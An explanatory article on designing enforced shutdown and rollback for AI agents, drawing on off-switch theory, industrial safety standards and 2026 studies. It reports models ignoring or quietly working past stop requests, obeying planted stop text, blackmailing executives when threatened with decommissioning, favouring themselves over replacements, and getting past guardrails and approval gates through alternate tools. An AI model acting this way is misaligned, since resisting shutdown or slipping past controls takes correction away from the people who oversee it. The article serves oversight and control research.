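# Shutdown and rollback of AI agents without the model's cooperation

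## What has to be stopped when an AI agent is stopped, and why not ask the model?

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, tools and permissions that let it take many steps, such as reading files, running code, sending messages and spending money. Shutting an agent down means ending its activity or its ability to affect anything. Rolling it back means restoring an earlier state, either of the model or of the agent's files and history. To shut an agent down, operators can tell the model to stop and rely on it to comply, or they can act on the systems around the model, which works whatever the model outputs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of interruption, cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that high-risk systems allow interruption "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". That wording does not specify what the button should act on.

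### One email, step by step

Suppose an owner asks an agent to tell a supplier that a delivery will be late. The *orchestrator*, the ordinary software that runs the agent, combines the owner's message, the standing instructions, the session history and a description of each available tool into one text. It sends that text to an *inference server*, a machine that holds the model's *weights* (the trained network's stored numbers) and uses them to compute an output. The output is also text, which in this case names an email tool and gives the address, subject and body in a fixed format.

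No email exists yet. The orchestrator reads the output, recognises the format and checks whether its settings allow this agent to use that tool. If they do, it passes the request to a mail program together with a *credential*, which is a key, password or token that lets a program use an account. The mail service checks the credential and delivers the message. The orchestrator then adds the confirmation to the history and sends the longer text back to the inference server for the next step. The loop runs until the model outputs a final answer or the orchestrator ends the session.

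A model asked to send an email "emits a request and nothing more", as Perez puts it. Likewise, a model's refusal to shut down has no effect unless the program that executes its output keeps running what it produces next. That program is conventional software, and an operator can halt it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. Ending a single agent's session leaves the weights unchanged, whereas switching off the inference server stops every agent it serves, which is usually many.

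Agents in real use also have parts that outlast any one session. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine, which served as a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Each had 20 gigabytes of persistent storage, a chat account, an email account and access to the command line. Files in the agent's workspace held its operating instructions, long-term memory and daily logs, and the agent could edit all of them. Two kinds of timer could start it without a human message: a "heartbeat", by default every 30 minutes, and jobs scheduled for set times, though both often failed to fire during the study. Closing the chat window does not stop such an agent, and ending its current session leaves the files, timers and credentials in place,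 along with any changes the agent has already made in the outside world.

### Killing, pausing, confining, rolling back

People use "stop" for several different operations. Killing ends the agent's activity or its ability to affect anything, and a *kill switch* is a mechanism that does so on command or on a trigger. Pausing keeps the agent's state so the work can resume. Confining leaves the agent running but limits what it can affect. Without the mail credential, the agent in the example could still draft a message to the supplier but could not send it. Rolling back restores either an earlier *weight version*, meaning one fixed and identified set of weights, or a *checkpoint*, meaning a saved copy of the agent's execution state, such as its history, files or memory. None of these operations removes the email from the supplier's inbox, so the only remedy is to send another email.

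An operator can request most of these operations or enforce them. Typing "stop now" into the conversation is a *requested stop*, which works only if the model complies. Revoking the credential is an *enforced stop*, which takes effect whatever the model outputs. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, separates the two, with one variable for the AI's decision to obey and another for whether the system and any subagents have shut down.

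An agent can keep running even when its output fully complies with a request to stop. Ash, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them confronted it in the chat channel and rejected each remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server. Ash wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but each new message triggered another turn and another reply. Training it to be more obedient would not have helped, because the software gave it no tool for muting the channel or halting its own processing.

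### Why a goal-directed system might not comply

One worry about requested stops comes from decision theory and predates today's language models. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better by continuing to run, so avoiding shutdown serves most goals even if nobody programmed in a drive to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument as a small game with an exact solution.

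In the game, a robot can take an action whose value to a human is *U*, a number about which the robot has beliefs but perhaps no certainty. The robot's aim is to benefit the human. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which yields *U*. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch (0) or let the action go ahead (*U*). The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is

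Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0},

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the worth of waiting. The second is the worth of the better alternative.

Suppose a robot believes its action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would be bad. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 4, and the robot does best to leave the switch alone. If the human chooses wrongly 30% of the time, waiting is worth only 3 and Δ falls to 1. At an error rate of 40%, Δ is zero and the robot has no incentive to wait. If the robot is instead certain the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting for a human who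 errs 30% of the time is worth 7, so the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that waiting is never the worse choice when the human is perfectly rational, and that a robot certain of the human's preferences does best to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

Deference in this game therefore depends on the robot's own uncertainty and its estimate of the human's competence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version, confirms that with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), another later version, gives each side private information and finds that giving either side more information can make the AI defer either more or less.

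A learning system raises a further problem, because interruptions can become part of what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. The interruptions make the outdoor job look less rewarding than the indoor one, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside. Whether it learns this bias depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value by assuming that the best available action will follow. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action that actually followed, even if an interruption forced it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, given enough exploration, still converges on the behaviour that would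 be best if nobody ever interrupted again. Sarsa does not, but a simple modification fixes this. The interruption in their model is enforced, since it overrides the agent's own choice of action, so their proof shows that an enforced stop need not teach a learner to avoid being stopped.

The most general argument comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, as restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026). Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent that can raise the chance of a press, lower it, or leave the button alone. Five of the theorem's six assumptions are familiar conditions on rational preference and planning, such as transitivity. The sixth is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only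 in what it did to the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects without a press will reliably act to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself. The theorem does not cover an agent with no preference between the two outcomes, but it covers all others. Perez notes a trade-off in Thornley's wider results, where properties that make an agent useful, such as patience, can also strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

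Thorstad disputes how far such results reach. Some natural replies reject the sixth assumption, because an agent could care whether it has tampered with its button. An agent may also have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, so showing that survival helps one goal does not show that it helps the whole set. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues about most ways of rearranging an agent's values reveal little about how any particular agent will behave. These objections weaken the case for expecting catastrophe, but they are much less help in designing a stop. Whichever side is right, compliance depends on the agent's goals, beliefs and uncertainty, which an operator cannot read off a running model. An enforced stop does not require the operator to know them.

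### What current models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond to a stop request partway through a task. It cuts off a recorded agent session at a random point, inserts the request and gives the model the next turn. The model can terminate, postpone, refuse, or ask for a signature check to confirm whether the request came from the trusted operator. Carrying on with the task counts as non-compliance. The study ran 63,000 trials, testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 sessions. The sessions came in equal parts from SWE-bench Verified (software repair tasks), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and recordings of real developers at work.

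Overall non-compliance was low, at 0.8% on the repair tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developer recordings. But it varied a great deal between models, and it rose sharply when Biyani and colleagues sent the requests as plain text with no signature to check. They also tested whether agents would stop when they shouldn't, by planting a fake stop request in a file or query result that the agent would read during its work.

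| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Halted by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

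*All figures are for Terminal-Bench 2, from Biyani and colleagues.*

The last two columns show a tradeoff between ignoring genuine stop requests and obeying planted ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine unsigned request, but a line of text in a data file halted it in 26 of 32 cases. Qwen 3.8 ignored every planted request and nearly half of the genuine ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a partial exception, with fairly low rates of both errors. When a stop command is only text in the model's input, the model has to guess who wrote it, so a model more inclined to obey genuine requests is also more likely to obey planted ones.

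Signatures help a good deal but do not guarantee compliance. On the developer recordings, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the software had confirmed the signature as genuine. Some of the stated reasons were mundane. When Kimi K3 received a warning that its token budget (the allowance of text the agent may process) had nearly run out, along with an order to terminate, it treated the message as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Many responses gave no reason. On both benchmarks, most of the non-compliant responses simply issued the next command for the task without refusing the order, so an operator who watched for refusals would have missed most of them.

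GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings when a signature was available. That is reassuring for a single agent, but at a rate of 0.3%, an operator who had to halt ten thousand sessions at once would leave thirty running. The trials also record only what the model output at one moment. As Biyani and colleagues note, a model's choice to terminate does not establish that any process has ended, and their test does not cover an agent that works to keep the request from ever arriving. The benchmark transcripts may also be unrealistic. Two other models, acting as judges, rated them as very likely to be tests, while the developer recordings scored about the same as transcripts from real deployments.

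Experiments that deliberately put models under pressure have produced much higher figures. Perez recounts a study by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models, placed in a simulated company and threatened with decommissioning, blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) looked for misconduct in more ordinary conditions. It ran 21 models through generated workplace scenarios that contained no harmful instruction and had another model judge the results. Scenarios involving a threat of shutdown or restriction led to a risky action in 15.8% of runs, compared with an average of 20.9% over all motives and 26.0% for scenarios that tempted the model to cut corners. The 15.8% covers misconduct such as deception or leaking data, not refusals to stop, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the table. It does suggest that self-preservation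 is one of the weaker causes of risky actions in everyday work.

Written instructions shift a model's behaviour but don't set a limit on it. In another test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to avoid legally or ethically questionable behaviour and reran 400 scenarios. Risky runs fell only from 20% to 17%, because the instruction removed about eight percentage points of risky runs but introduced about five points of new ones.

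A model's stated attitude to shutdown is no more reliable. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) had 23 models judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. For most of the models, the assigned role overrode the merits of the upgrade in more than 40% of cases. The study tested the models' judgements, not whether they would act to save themselves, but it gives a reason not to take a model's word about whether it should be replaced.

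An agent can also obey a shutdown order from the wrong person. In another case that Shapira and colleagues report, a stranger changed a chat display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the two had already spoken, the agent compared user numbers and refused. The stranger then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the name, complied with an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and handed over administrative access. If a stop works by persuading the model, anyone who can write to the model can try to use it.

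### A kill switch made of words

A "kill switch" may only request a stop rather than enforce one. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) studies what it calls an external kill switch, a passage of text on a web page that is supposed to halt a misbehaving agent when the agent reads it. "External" describes where the text sits, and the stop still works only if the model complies.

The KILLBENCH benchmark gives web agents 550 harmful tasks, such as harvesting personal data or probing a site for weaknesses, and places text meant to stop the agent on the second page it visits. The study compared four kinds of text: a hand-written command to halt, a string of characters optimised to trigger refusals, a legal notice citing real statutes, and AutoGuard, a hidden passage that an automated search selected because it led models to conclude that their task was illegitimate. The main score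 is the share of runs that halted immediately, excluding those in which the model refused before reaching the text.

The best result was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against a version of Grok-4.3 that also processes images. Averaged over all models and set-ups, AutoGuard halted 47.1% of runs, the hand-written command 46.3%, the legal notice 22.6% and the optimised string 3.7%. These figures are an upper bound, because the benchmark ensures that the agent sees the text. Results also varied greatly by model. The average across the four texts was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences, such as the one between AutoGuard and the hand-written command, mean little.

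Anyone who runs an agent for harmful ends can weaken these stop signals by telling the agent to ignore them. When the agent's standing instructions told it to ignore stop signals on web pages, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4% and the hand-written command's to 7.7%. The signals also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 completed 78.66% of legitimate tasks on clean pages, 22.00% on pages with AutoGuard and 0.80% on pages with the hand-written command.

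Lee and colleagues chose this design because a website owner has no access to the agent's weights or servers, and so can influence the agent itself only through text. But the owner also controls the website. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used its own defences to stop an intrusion by OpenAI agents, without knowing whose agents they were.

### What a request is still good for

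However, an abrupt stop can do damage, and a cooperating model can prevent some of it. An agent killed halfway through moving records between two databases leaves them inconsistent. Given a moment's notice, the model can output the steps that finish or undo the current operation, save the work and list what remains. Perez points to process plants, where trained operators shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the hazardous release it is meant to prevent.

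Some of the non-compliance in the shutdown trials looks like a clumsy attempt at the same thing. On the developer recordings, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses agreed to stop without asking for a delay, but still chose the option to postpone. In one benchmark trial, Kimi K3 verified the request and then put off stopping because a finished repair was still "unsubmitted". A system can allow for this by sending the request first, giving the model a short fixed time to tidy up, and ending the session at the deadline whatever the model has output by then. The model's cooperation then affects only how cleanly the session ends.

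A drawback of the notice period is that it also warns the agent. Thirty seconds to save its work does little harm if the agent has merely run over budget. But an agent that is leaking data or interfering with its own controls can use that time to continue, so the operator does better to revoke its credentials first and deal with the unfinished work afterwards.

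## What makes a stop independent of the model?

Part of a stop may still rely on the model even when the operator believes the stop is enforced. Even with a real button and conventional software behind it, the agent may supply the signal that triggers the stop or write the log that confirms it. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines independence in a protective system as the ability "to act alone", without depending on other control systems or shared utilities. For an AI agent, there can be a hidden dependence in how the stop is executed, what triggers it, the evidence people consult, or the recovery afterwards.

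### Where a dependence can hide

*Execution* concerns who or what carries out the stop. Many developers build their orchestrators from ready-made agent frameworks, which usually include an approval gate that pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks and found the same flaw in all five that had such a gate. When the model requested two actions in the same step, the gate paused the one it guarded but the other went ahead, so a person could reject the plan after part of it had already been carried out. In trials with live models, an action got through this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. Whether the gate worked depended on how the models happened to arrange their requests, even though they were not resisting the pause.

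The *trigger* is whatever sets off the stop. Suppose the orchestrator pauses for human review whenever the agent marks an outgoing email as sensitive. The orchestrator enforces the pause, but the model decides whether it happens. A counter at the mail service that pauses the agent after fifty messages doesn't rely on the model's label. Often a person triggers the stop instead, but people can fail to respond correctly. HSE's guidance assumes that a plant operator will typically do so one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

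*Evidence* means the records that people use to decide on a stop or to check that it worked. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could edit their own daily logs, so anyone who confirmed a shutdown from those logs would have been relying on the agent's own account. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, treats the agent's self-reports, its memory and the plain-language text that its tools return as untrusted. It also separates permission from success. Permission to act does not establish that the action had the intended effect, so something outside the agent has to observe the result.

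*Recovery* depends on who decides what to restore. Suppose the orchestrator restarts a stopped agent from the latest checkpoint that the agent itself marked as sound. If the agent's memory contains a harmful instruction, the agent may well have marked that memory as sound, and the restart will then restore the instruction that caused the stop.

### Three older versions of the problem

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the main danger as a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs that subverted the operating system's controls. An agent with command-line access is in much the same position.

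Anderson's panel proposed building secure systems around a *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, and the system must always invoke it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because nobody can vouch for a mechanism too large to examine. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards.

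A Honeywell computer of the time failed on all counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote data by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off. This made the operating system part of the security mechanism. With its supporting software, it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to check. Several teams that tried to break into the system succeeded.

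*Kairos* (2026) applies the reference monitor to language-model agents, placing it where the host computer exchanges data with the outside and invoking it on every incoming and outgoing event. The paper also notes that whether an action is legitimate often depends on where the agent got its instructions and what its owner intended, which a monitor can only estimate. A monitor that can only allow or refuse actions will therefore block some legitimate actions or let some attacks through. *Kairos* adds a third option, which is to hold an action's effect in a staging area while the agent continues, then release or discard it later. The monitor then has to tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will continue as if the action had taken place.

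In chemical plants, faults as well as attackers can disable a safeguard. An ordinary control system keeps temperature and pressure within their normal range, and a safety system shuts the process down when they leave it. IEC 61511, a standard from the international standards body for electrical technology (IEC, 2003), requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the safety standard. Where safety and ordinary functions share equipment, neither a fault in the ordinary software nor "programming access" to it may cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. The condition on programming access fits AI agents closely, since many of them write code and change settings as part of their work.

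By default, the standard also requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the safety system's computer. Once the safety system has brought the process to a safe state, the process must stay there until someone starts a reset. These requirements come from the 2003 text; IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) is a later edition.

Two separate systems can still fail together. The standard calls for designers to look for common causes, such as a substance that clogs both a relief valve and the sensor meant to detect the rising pressure. HSE's guidance adds shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and staff. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide for plant owners, describes designs ranging from systems with separate networks, separate engineering workstations and often separate suppliers to systems that share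 a network, then a workstation, and finally a controller. It describes full physical separation as a legacy approach and integrated systems as increasingly common. It also warns that the risk of cyberattack grows with integration, and that a single team may end up maintaining both systems.

In a cloud deployment, a company may run its agent and its kill switch on different machines but manage both through one administrator account. Anyone who obtains that account can disable the switch without touching the machine it runs on, and that includes an agent with rights over the control plane (the systems that configure, start and stop other systems).

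A third precedent, from stock markets, concerns ownership as well as engineering. By 2010 some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's own identifier, much as an agent acts with its owner's credential. Under "naked" access, no check stood between the customer's software and the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, describes a faulty program that places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

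The rule therefore requires automatic checks, under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", before an order reaches the exchange. A broker may buy the software from a supplier that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's own staff may adjust it. The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran the controls would be "policing itself". It allowed a narrow exception for customers that are registered brokers themselves, which may take on particular checks they are better placed to perform.

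A company can have formal control over its safeguards and still lose it in practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that relied on suppliers' tools without understanding how they worked, and firms that let a trading venue alone set their financial limits. A company that runs its agents behind a purchased gateway and keeps the supplier's default limits could easily end up in the same position.

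### Four properties of a control the agent cannot avoid

*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) combines these ideas for AI agents. The kernel is a program, separate from the agent, that must authorize every consequential action. Dobrin and Chmiel derive four properties that such a control needs, none of which they consider sufficient by itself.

The control has to run in a separate process from the agent. The agent may read the control's interface but must not be able to write to its code, settings, decision logic or stored data. If they share a process, code that the agent runs can replace the control or change its results, and the operator may not notice.

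It must also sit on the only path to action. Every consequential action passes through the control before taking effect, and the deployment offers no other route. Otherwise the agent can leave the control uncalled, or reach the same result with a tool that the control does not cover. *Who Holds the Pen?* expresses the requirement as a test. For a protected kind of action *a*, the control counts as preventive only if

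¬∃*p* [Reachable(*p*) ∧ EffectEq(*p*, *a*) ∧ BypassesAuth(*p*, *a*)].

The agent must not be able to reach any path *p* that has the same effect as *a* but avoids the authorization step. To apply the test to the email example, an engineer would map every tool, subprocess and data store the agent can reach and look for another way to get a message to the supplier. An agent with a general web browser would probably fail the test, because it could send the message from a webmail page. The test covers only mapped paths, and the design explicitly excludes undeclared channels from its scope.

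Third, the control must be *fail-closed*, meaning that the system denies action when the control is missing, unreachable or broken. The system treats an error, a garbled answer or an invalid signature as a refusal of the request. The agent does not start without a working control, and it halts consequential actions if the control disappears during operation.

Finally, signed evidence has to exist outside the controlled system. Each action that the control allows adds an entry to a log that outsiders can verify, and the operator signs the chain of entries with a key that the control does not hold. If a compromised control approves everything, an outsider who has the policy, the requests and the operator's public key can recompute what the decisions should have been and find the mismatch. This detects the failure afterwards but does not prevent it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a related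 design that ties permission more closely to evidence, because its gateway denies an action whenever it cannot reach the store where it records evidence.

The four properties cover execution and evidence well. They cover the trigger only to the extent that the operator sets the policy, and they don't cover recovery. A kernel could block every action while the orchestrator restarted the agent from a checkpoint the agent chose. None of the four corresponds to IEC's clause that keeps a plant in its safe state until a reset.

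### Four designs compared

The table applies these properties to four common ways of limiting an agent.

| Design | Separate process | Only path to action | Fail-closed | Signed evidence outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in the system prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Guardrail library in the agent's process | No | No | Only when called | No |
| Policy service that the agent chooses to call | Yes | No | Only when called | Possible, but incomplete |
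| Gateway that holds the only credentials | Yes | Yes, for actions that need those credentials | Yes, for those actions | Only if someone else holds the signing key |

A system prompt holds the agent's standing instructions, so a rule written there, such as "stop if the owner asks", is only a requested stop.

A guardrail library is only partly independent of the model, even though it is conventional code and doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. Dobrin and Chmiel examine two such products, Galileo Agent Control and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Both run their checks inside the agent's process, at points where a developer has attached them, so they miss any action that takes another route. Galileo's own launch material describes a production agent that got past an output check by carrying out the action through a different tool. Galileo chose this design because a library inside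 the process can inspect every step of the agent's work, whereas a gateway can inspect only what crosses the boundary. Dobrin and Chmiel suggest combining the two approaches, with the richer policies running at a control point that the agent cannot avoid.

Moving the policy to another machine protects the policy, but the model can still bypass it if it has another way to act. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built an authorization gateway on a separate host and connected two agent programs to it. When those programs kept their built-in tools for the command line, files and the web, the model used these tools to take the sensitive action without going through the gateway. It didn't need to attack anything, because the gateway didn't check calls to the built-in tools.

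Kodathala offers three ways to close the gap. The first two are a checker that looks for overlapping tools and a deployment profile that restricts outgoing network connections. The third and strongest is a broker that keeps the credentials on the gateway and uses them only after authorizing a call. In the email example, the agent would have to ask the gateway to send the message, because a direct request to the mail service would fail. By default, the *aiAuthZ* gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's software carries out the call. The product therefore fits in either of the last two rows of the table, depending on how the operator sets it up.

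The credential broker also makes it simple to stop an agent. The operator changes one setting on the gateway, and the agent can no longer reach any account behind it. The operator does not have to find copies of a password or wait for one to expire.

Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on the incidents that Shapira and colleagues recorded. Among the models with complete results, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model, and the gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision. On a separate set of banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

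Those results hold only for calls that pass through the gateway, and Kodathala lists several limitations. If an attacker's text acts under the active user's authority, only that user's limits apply. A series of permitted calls can add up to a harmful result. An intruder who rewrites the entire log will go undetected unless someone has stored the log's latest fingerprint elsewhere. Credentials also protect only the actions that require them. An agent with a command line can delete files on its own machine without a password, so the operator still needs to sandbox it.

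Khan repairs leaking approval gates with SoundGate, an external program that must admit every action before it takes effect. It blocked every violation measured across the six frameworks and added about one millisecond per write. This guarantee also holds only when every path to action goes through SoundGate. Khan shows two ways to use the operating system to enforce this for network traffic, but shared files and communication between local programs need further measures.

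### What the tests of the kernel found

Dobrin and Chmiel tested their kernel on a "world model", a program whose automated research loop proposes and applies changes to its own components, which is a harder case than an agent sending email. They built an exact replica of the production system and drove it with an adversary designed to escape. The adversary could forge and replay operator tokens, create signing keys, and try to disguise which component it was changing.

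Of 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the kernel permitted the 296 harmless ones and refused the 704 that targeted the protected core, which included the policy and the kernel itself. Dobrin and Chmiel then engaged the kill switch by setting the permitted level of autonomy to zero. The kernel refused a further 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless. Those 91 refusals show that the switch stops all modifications, whereas a filter would have kept letting harmless ones through.

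A separate campaign of 6,240 authorization requests recorded no bypass. The compiled version of the kernel answered 6,038 of them over a network connection. It denied 3,015 forged directives and accepted a genuine one from the operator, but it denied the genuine one too when the kill switch was engaged.

They also proved parts of the fail-closed logic by machine. They used the theorem prover Z3 to prove, for a mathematical model of the gate, that a correctly configured gate passes an action only if the kernel has allowed it and the answer arrived without a transmission error. They used a second tool, Kani, to check the production code for a *circuit breaker*, which blocks requests after the kernel becomes unreachable. The breaker can be operating normally, blocking, or testing whether the kernel has returned. Its decision also depends on whether a waiting period has ended and whether a trial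 request is already under way, which makes 12 possible cases. With Kani, they proved that no request gets through while the breaker is blocking and the waiting period is still running, and that only one trial request can be under way at a time.

A proof over all twelve cases is conclusive for that function, but the function is a small part of the system. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that checks signatures, maintains the log and evaluates the policy, but did not prove it correct. The proof also assumes that the breaker's information about the kernel is accurate. It remains an open question whether heavy traffic could leave the breaker with outdated information showing the kernel as reachable.

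None of the 704 attacks succeeded, but they all came from one purpose-built adversary running on a deterministic system, so they are weak evidence of what a language model would attempt with a general set of tools. Zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence only if the attempts were independent samples of everything an agent might try. Dobrin and Chmiel work for ARYA Labs, the company that makes the kernel, and had not yet commissioned an outside attack team. They state that the count covers only the kinds of attack they tested, and that they checked the kernel's decisions without confirming that the permitted changes took lasting effect. Anderson wrote in 1972 that an unsuccessful attack exercise leaves the security of a system unknown.

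The design also assumes that the host computer, the network around it and the systems that hold the operator's keys are secure. Anyone with the operator's key can sign a malicious policy, and the log will only help others discover it later. An agent that administers its own host would violate the assumption that the host is secure.

A drawback of failing closed is that someone who cannot get past the kernel may still be able to overwhelm it with requests, and every agent that depends on it will then stop working. Dobrin and Chmiel describe this as an outage that preserves correctness and leave the operator to deal with it. Failing closed is still the right choice for many agents, since a late email does less harm than an unauthorized payment. It is less suitable for an agent partway through a task that is dangerous to abandon.

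HSE's guidance distinguishes passive protective actions, such as cutting the power, which need little else to work, from active ones, such as emergency cooling, which depend heavily on utilities. Refusing an agent's next request is passive. Repairing a half-finished transfer between two databases is active because it needs a network and credentials, which the stop may have just removed. An operator who wants to be able to do both has to give the repair credentials and a network route separate from the agent's.

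### Who has to provide the stop

In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries reached a consensus on AI safety in Singapore that includes a principle of *interruptibility*. Under this principle, human operators should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Reversal requires more than the kernel, which can block an action before it happens but cannot undo it afterward.

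The principle makes developers of agents responsible for building the shutdown and override mechanisms and placing them outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. Developers also provide a range of interventions, from slowing or pausing the agent to isolating it or ending it completely. Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, decide when to intervene, in proportion to the seriousness of the problem. Whoever controls the execution environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, must reverse the agent's effects on it where necessary. A related principle calls for monitoring that does not depend on the agent's own reports, and allows the developer, the platform or a separate operator to provide it.

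This division reflects how companies build agents today, when one firm may supply the model, another the orchestrator and a third the servers. It also means that no single party has the duty to reverse an agent's effects when two parties share control of the environment. The SEC faced a comparable chain of brokers, customers and software suppliers, and made the broker with market access responsible for ensuring that the controls worked, regardless of who wrote the software. Deployers and platform providers can assign responsibility by contract, naming in advance the party that will reverse an agent's actions after a stop.

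## Where can a running agent be stopped, from the software to the power supply?

When different firms supply the model, the orchestrator and the servers, each firm can stop only some parts of a running agent, and stopping one part usually leaves the others working. Perez identifies six places where an agent can be stopped: the model, the agent's interfaces to tools and services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the electricity supply. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that run from physical infrastructure up to software and communications.

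The table combines the two maps and divides some sites further, because a password and a cloud account, for example, may have different owners.

| Site | Who controls it | What stops | What keeps running | How fast | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User access | Model provider | Requests from blocked accounts or addresses | The model, for everyone else | At the next request | Little, if the provider can single out the user |
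| Model inference | Model provider | New outputs | The orchestrator and any tool calls already issued | Seconds | Every other agent and user on those servers |
| Orchestrator | Deployer or its cloud company | The agent's loop and new tool calls | The model, and work already passed to other services | Seconds | The agent's unfinished work |
| Tools and connectors | Deployer | One kind of action | The agent, which may try another tool | At the next call | Other agents that share the tool |
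| Credentials | Deployer, or the service that issued them | Use of one account | The agent, and any credentials nobody knows about | At once if the service checks every call, otherwise at expiry | Other programs that share the credential |
| Network | Deployer, data-centre operator or internet carriers | Traffic on the blocked routes | Computation inside the machine, and traffic on other routes | Seconds on one's own network, much longer across many carriers | Other traffic on those routes |
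| Cloud account | Cloud provider or its customer | Every machine under the account | Copies under other accounts or on private hardware | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs there |
| Chips | Nobody yet; in proposals, whoever signs the licences | All computing on the chip | Programs on other processors, and chips without the switch | When the current licence runs out | Every job on the chip |
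| Electrical power | Data-centre operator; the utility, for the grid supply | Equipment that actually loses power | Anything on backup power | Seconds inside the building, much longer if it takes a court order | Other tenants, stored logs and possibly the grid |

*Times are rough and run from the moment the person in control decides to act, except for the court order.*

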